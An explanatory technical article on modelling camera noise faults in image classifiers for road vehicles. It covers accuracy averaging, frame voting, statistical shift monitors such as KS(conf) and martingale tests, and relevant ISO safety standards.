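The test images in the third step should show the scenes in which the fault occurs. Noise is strongest in dim light, when pictures are often harder to classify, so adding night-time noise to daylight pictures would make the measured accuracy too high.

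### Why one average variance misleads

It is tempting to skip the fourth step and read the accuracy curve once, at the average noise variance. The earlier test set with three groups of margins shows what goes wrong. Its accuracy is 99.2% at σ = 0.1 and 70.4% at σ = 1. Suppose that σ is 0.1 in 95% of frames and, because of an intermittent fault, 1.0 in the other 5%. The expected accuracy is

0.95 × 99.2% + 0.05 × 70.4% = 97.8%.

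The average variance is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595, which corresponds to σ ≈ 0.24. The curve gives 92.5% accuracy at that σ, so using the average variance more than triples the estimated error rate, from 2.2% to 7.5%. But no frame has σ = 0.24. The faulty frames raise the average variance a lot, but they can lower the overall accuracy by at most 5 percentage points because they make up only 5% of the frames.

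The shortcut can also give too low an error rate. If σ is 0.05 in 90% of frames and 0.2 in the other 10%, the true error rate is 0.55%. But the average variance corresponds to σ ≈ 0.08, where the curve is still nearly flat and gives an error rate of 0.19%.

Even the correct average of 97.8% does not show that accuracy falls to 70.4% during the fault. Only 5% of frames are faulty, but they produce about two-thirds of the errors. The average also depends heavily on how often the fault occurs, which is usually the least certain number in the model. Expected accuracy would be 99.0% if the fault affected 1% of frames and 96.4% if it affected 10%. A useful fault model therefore reports the accuracy during each fault as well as the overall average.

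### Why persistence matters

A fault in 5% of frames could mean one bad frame in every 20 or a single failure lasting 72 minutes a day. Expected accuracy is the same in both cases, but the consequences may be very different, because many systems combine several frames before they act.

Suppose that there are two classes and that fresh noise misleads the classifier in 30% of frames, independently each time. A majority vote over five frames is wrong when at least three are wrong, which has a probability of

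10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16.

A majority vote over five frames cuts the error rate from 30% to 16% if the noise is fresh in each frame. A fixed pattern, such as a group of stuck pixels, can repeat the same error in all five frames if the scene hardly changes. All five frames are then wrong together in 30% of cases, compared with 0.24% for fresh noise, and the vote is still wrong 30% of the time. If the camera or the object moves, the pattern covers a different part of the object in each frame, and voting can help again.

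Voting also helps less when some images are much closer to the decision boundary than others. At σ = 1, the three groups in the earlier test set have error rates of 42%, 31% and 16%, which average 29.6%. If every image had that average rate, a five-frame vote would be wrong 15.8% of the time. With the three separate rates, the vote is wrong 18.6% of the time, because voting does little for the images with the smallest margins.

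### Detecting a shift from confidence scores

A monitor can look for changes in the pictures, in the network's internal features or in its outputs. The simplest output to watch is the confidence, the probability that the network assigns to its chosen label. *KS(conf)* (Sun and Lampert, 2018) applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard way to compare two distributions, to these confidences.

Before the system goes into use, the developer runs the classifier on a large set of ordinary images and stores the confidences. In use, the monitor converts each new confidence to a rank, the share of stored confidences below it. If nothing has changed, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30% of them should be below 0.3, for example. For each batch of m images, the monitor finds the largest difference between the actual and expected shares. It raises an alarm when this gap exceeds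 about

√(ln(2/α)/(2m)),

where α is the chosen probability of a false alarm in each batch. With α = 1%, the threshold is 0.49 for 10 images, 0.16 for 100 and 0.05 for 1,000. Larger batches can therefore reveal smaller changes, but they take longer to fill.

Batch size also affects how well the monitor detects intermittent faults. If 5% of the frames in a batch are faulty, the fault can shift the shares by at most 0.05, about the same as the threshold for 1,000 images. Faulty frames scattered evenly through the video could therefore go undetected, whereas 1,000 consecutive faulty frames would fill a whole batch.

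A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for continuous use. At 30 frames a second, a camera produces 2,592 batches of 1,000 images each day, which would cause about 26 false alarms. Setting α to 0.001% would reduce this to about one every 39 days and raise the threshold only from 0.051 to 0.078. These figures assume that the images are independent. Sun and Lampert drew their batches at random, but consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, so a drive through a tunnel could set off the alarm even if the camera has no fault.

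#### Noise and pixel defects that KS(conf) missed

Sun and Lampert tested KS(conf) on five networks trained on ImageNet. They recorded the normal confidences on 50,000 images and ran the tests on 100,000 others. They added Gaussian noise at seven levels from 5 to 100 grey levels (σ ≈ 0.02 to 0.39). They call these values variances, but their formula uses them as standard deviations.

The monitor did not detect the weakest noise, 5 grey levels, on VGG19 or on NASNet-A Large, the most accurate of the five networks, even with large batches. On NASNet-A Large, noise of 10 grey levels was also almost undetectable. Detection became reliable on all five networks as the noise grew stronger. Because Sun and Lampert did not use labels, their experiment doesn't show whether the undetected noise lowered accuracy.

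To simulate pixel defects, they turned between 1% and 100% of the pixels black or white. Most of the networks were already less confident at 1%, but NASNet-A Large's confidence hardly changed. Even 1% is more than 2,000 times the defect density expected after ten years of normal ageing, so these results are weak evidence of how a few isolated bad pixels would affect the networks.

As the share of defective pixels rose to 60%, NASNet-A Large became less confident, as expected, but above 60% its confidence rose again. When every pixel was randomly black or white, it labelled every image "window screen" and was more confident than on clean pictures. A monitor that raises an alarm only when average confidence falls would miss this failure. Average confidence must also return to its normal value somewhere between 60% and 100% defective pixels, and even a monitor that checks for both rises and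 falls in the average would miss the damage at that point.

A similar problem arose with undamaged pictures of bobcats, which were not among the networks' classes. The networks were more confident on these than on ordinary test images. With batches of 1,000 images and α = 1%, KS(conf) detected the bobcats every time, while a test for lower average confidence never did.

Weak noise is easier to detect in the image itself. In a flat patch of 10,000 pixels with independent noise, the spread of the pixel values gives σ to within about 0.7%, so a single frame could reveal the noise that KS(conf) missed. In their survey of safety monitors, Ferreira and colleagues rate such signal-processing checks as good at detecting sensor defects and lighting changes but poor at detecting unfamiliar objects.

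### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test checks whether a batch of camera images could have come from the same distribution as a batch of clean images. Comparing thousands of pixels directly works badly, so *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) first reduced each image to a few numbers. The best method overall used the ten class probabilities from an ordinary classifier. It ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each probability and raised an alarm if any of the ten was significant at 0.05/10 = 0.005, which keeps the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

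The table shows how often this method detected Gaussian noise. The figures combine results for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with noise on 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The σ values are presumably in grey levels.

| Noise | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| σ = 10 | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| σ = 100 | 63% | 87% | 100% |

Even with 10,000 images, the method detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time, hardly more than the 5% allowed for false alarms. At σ = 10, it still missed the noise more than half the time. Classifier outputs are therefore a poor way to detect a slowly worsening sensor in its early stages.

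### Monitors that update with every frame

Repeating a test on every batch produces more false alarms the longer the monitor runs. Martingale monitors avoid this by keeping a running score that behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on each new observation at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. If nothing has changed, the probability that the score ever reaches C is at most 1/C. With an alarm threshold of 100, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

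Hindy and colleagues used this method for the taxiing aircraft described earlier. A small network receives two images and predicts which is more recent. Without a shift, it can do no better than chance. A correct prediction multiplies the wealth by e/(0.5 + 0.5e) ≈ 1.46, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.54. Reaching the threshold of 100 therefore takes at least 13 predictions, even if all are correct. Raising the threshold to 1,000 would reduce the false-alarm limit to 0.1% and increase the minimum only to 19.

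As the images gradually got worse, this monitor raised an alarm after 14.9 steps on average, compared with 38.1 for an older martingale method. Neither gave a false alarm. Without intervention, the plane would have left the runway after about 105 steps. Hindy and colleagues describe the damage as Gaussian noise, but in their appendix they specify a 15-by-15-pixel kernel and call the images blurred. The result may therefore apply to blur instead of noise.

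A second monitor tracked the aircraft's position and heading errors. A damaged sensor set off the image monitor first, while a new airport set off the error monitor first, so the order of the alarms indicated the cause. Knowing the cause made the repair more effective. The damage raised the mean squared error from 0.17 to 0.885. Replacing the sensor brought it back to 0.175, while retraining on all the data equally only reduced it to 0.549.

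#### Faults after a long period without problems

Cameras usually work normally for a long time before they fail. During that time, a martingale monitor's bets tend to lose wealth, which the monitor must recover before it can raise an alarm. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) measured this effect in an earlier method, whose median detection delay grew roughly ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal observations.

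Liu and colleagues' monitor divides its starting wealth among many gamblers who begin betting at different times. They hold cash until their turn to start, so a gambler who starts just after the fault has lost nothing. But each controls only a small share of the wealth, so if the fault comes after t normal observations, the monitor has to make up for a factor of roughly t. The detection delay therefore grows only with the logarithm of t, and Liu and colleagues prove that no monitor with the same guarantee against false alarms can avoid logarithmic growth. In tests on synthetic data and ImageNet-C, their monitor detected shifts that came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations two to five times faster than earlier monitors did.

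The method can't detect every shift. Like KS(conf), it ranks a score for each new image, such as the classifier's uncertainty, against a stored reference set. It then bets on whether the average rank differs from one half. To allow for error in the reference set, it also subtracts a penalty from the return on each bet. The penalty is at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where n is the number of reference images and δ is the accepted risk that the set is misleading. With 1,000 images and δ = 5%, the maximum penalty is 0.043. A fault that moves the average rank by less than that may never raise an alarm. The method may also miss a fault that raises some scores and lowers others but leaves the average rank at one half, although KS(conf) could detect it.

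Recent monitors that use windows of images still have to trade speed against reliability. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), the software packages Alibi-Detect and NannyML both generally detected shifts more often with larger windows, but a larger window takes longer to fill, and the monitor then needs time to process it. According to *Deciding When to Decide* (2026), a monitor that checks the latest w observations every s observations should detect a sufficiently harmful sudden change within w + s − 2 observations. With w = 1,000 and s = 100, that is 1,098 frames, or about 37 seconds at 30 frames a second. Such a monitor would catch most of a 72-minute failure but could easily miss a one-second burst.

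### A shift is not the same as a loss of accuracy

All the monitors above except the one in *Deciding When to Decide* check for changes in the data, but these changes may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues' tests found a statistically clear shift between MNIST's own training and test images, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. This shift did not harm the classifier. Photographs of objects taken from new angles also triggered the test without lowering accuracy.

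Rejecting every shifted image can do more harm than good. In the three-group test set, accuracy at σ = 0.1 is 99.2%, so a perfect noise detector that rejected all these images would discard about 130 correct labels for every wrong one. At σ = 1, it would discard only 2.4 correct labels for every wrong one.

In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021), Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues measured the two abilities separately. They tested three monitors on 79 data sets with noise, unfamiliar classes and other changes. The monitors examined a small network's inputs, internal features and outputs. Each monitor judged one image at a time and, when it raised an alarm, cancelled the classifier's label. Overall, the monitors were no better than random at detecting the changes.

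The monitors also made results on normal images worse, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for random ones. On normal pictures of German traffic signs, the classifier scored 0.96 alone and 0.50 to 0.64 with a monitor. On CIFAR-10, its score fell from 0.74 to between 0.53 and 0.64. The classifier was a small, old design and the monitors date from 2021 or earlier, so newer combinations might do better. A single image also gives a monitor much less evidence than the large batches that KS(conf) uses.

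Monitoring accuracy directly requires some information about the correct labels. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that uses labelled images from operation. The method compares a lower limit for the classifier's running average error with an upper limit for its error before deployment. A harmless shift should not raise an alarm, because it doesn't increase the error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) follows the same principle, raising an alarm only when the running error has grown too much.

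A running average of the error rate responds slowly to a fault after a long normal period. Suppose a classifier has classified 10,000 frames with an error rate of 0.8% when a fault raises the rate to 29.6%. The running average rises by 5 percentage points only after about 2,100 faulty frames, even if someone labels each one immediately.

Labelling a few well-chosen images takes less work. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second network to tell new images from old ones, then checked the first classifier's labels on the images that looked most clearly new. This correctly separated harmful shifts from harmless ones and required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. For a camera fault, if the developer has already measured the accuracy curve, the monitor can instead estimate σ from the picture and look up the expected accuracy, provided the fault resembles the noise used to measure the curve.

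### What the safety standards ask

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to camera systems in road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), these malfunctions include random hardware faults and systematic ones, such as design errors. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, and hazards from foreseeable misuse.

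Possenti and colleagues assign hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262. Weather and other outside conditions fall under ISO 21448, as events that can expose a weakness in the system. The same noise, say with σ = 0.38, could come from a defective readout circuit, which is a fault under ISO 26262, or from a working camera in near darkness, which is a limitation under ISO 21448. Both analyses can use the same accuracy curve, but they need different data on how often the noise occurs, such as component failure rates for the defect and driving records for the darkness.

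A monitor can count as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a monitor can contribute diagnostic coverage by detecting a classifier's failures, and can reduce risk by switching the vehicle to a safe state. The failures that KS(conf) missed show why a developer has to measure that coverage separately for each fault at each size.

ISO 21448 requires numerical acceptance criteria. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, defines such a criterion as a minimum probability that the system's output is acceptable, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. Like the average in the fourth step of the fault model, this probability can hide low accuracy during a fault. The classifier with 97.8% expected accuracy would meet a criterion of 97% despite being only 70.4% accurate during the fault. Burton notes that safety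 requirements can also include a limit on successive errors, which would address persistent faults, and robustness to sensor noise.

Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions neural networks, as *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) points out. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI in road vehicles and recommends redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that developers should derive the AI system's safety requirements from sources that include a definition of the inputs it will receive, safety analyses, and weaknesses discovered in operation. For a camera, the input definition would have to state the expected noise levels and faults, which the first two steps of a fault model provide.

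ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how accurate the classifier must be. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it assumes that developers have already translated the whole vehicle's acceptable risk into target error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that this translation does not yet exist for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves under limited conditions and hand control back to a person when necessary. A fault model can predict 70.4% accuracy during a fault, but whether that is acceptable depends on what the vehicle does with a wrong label.
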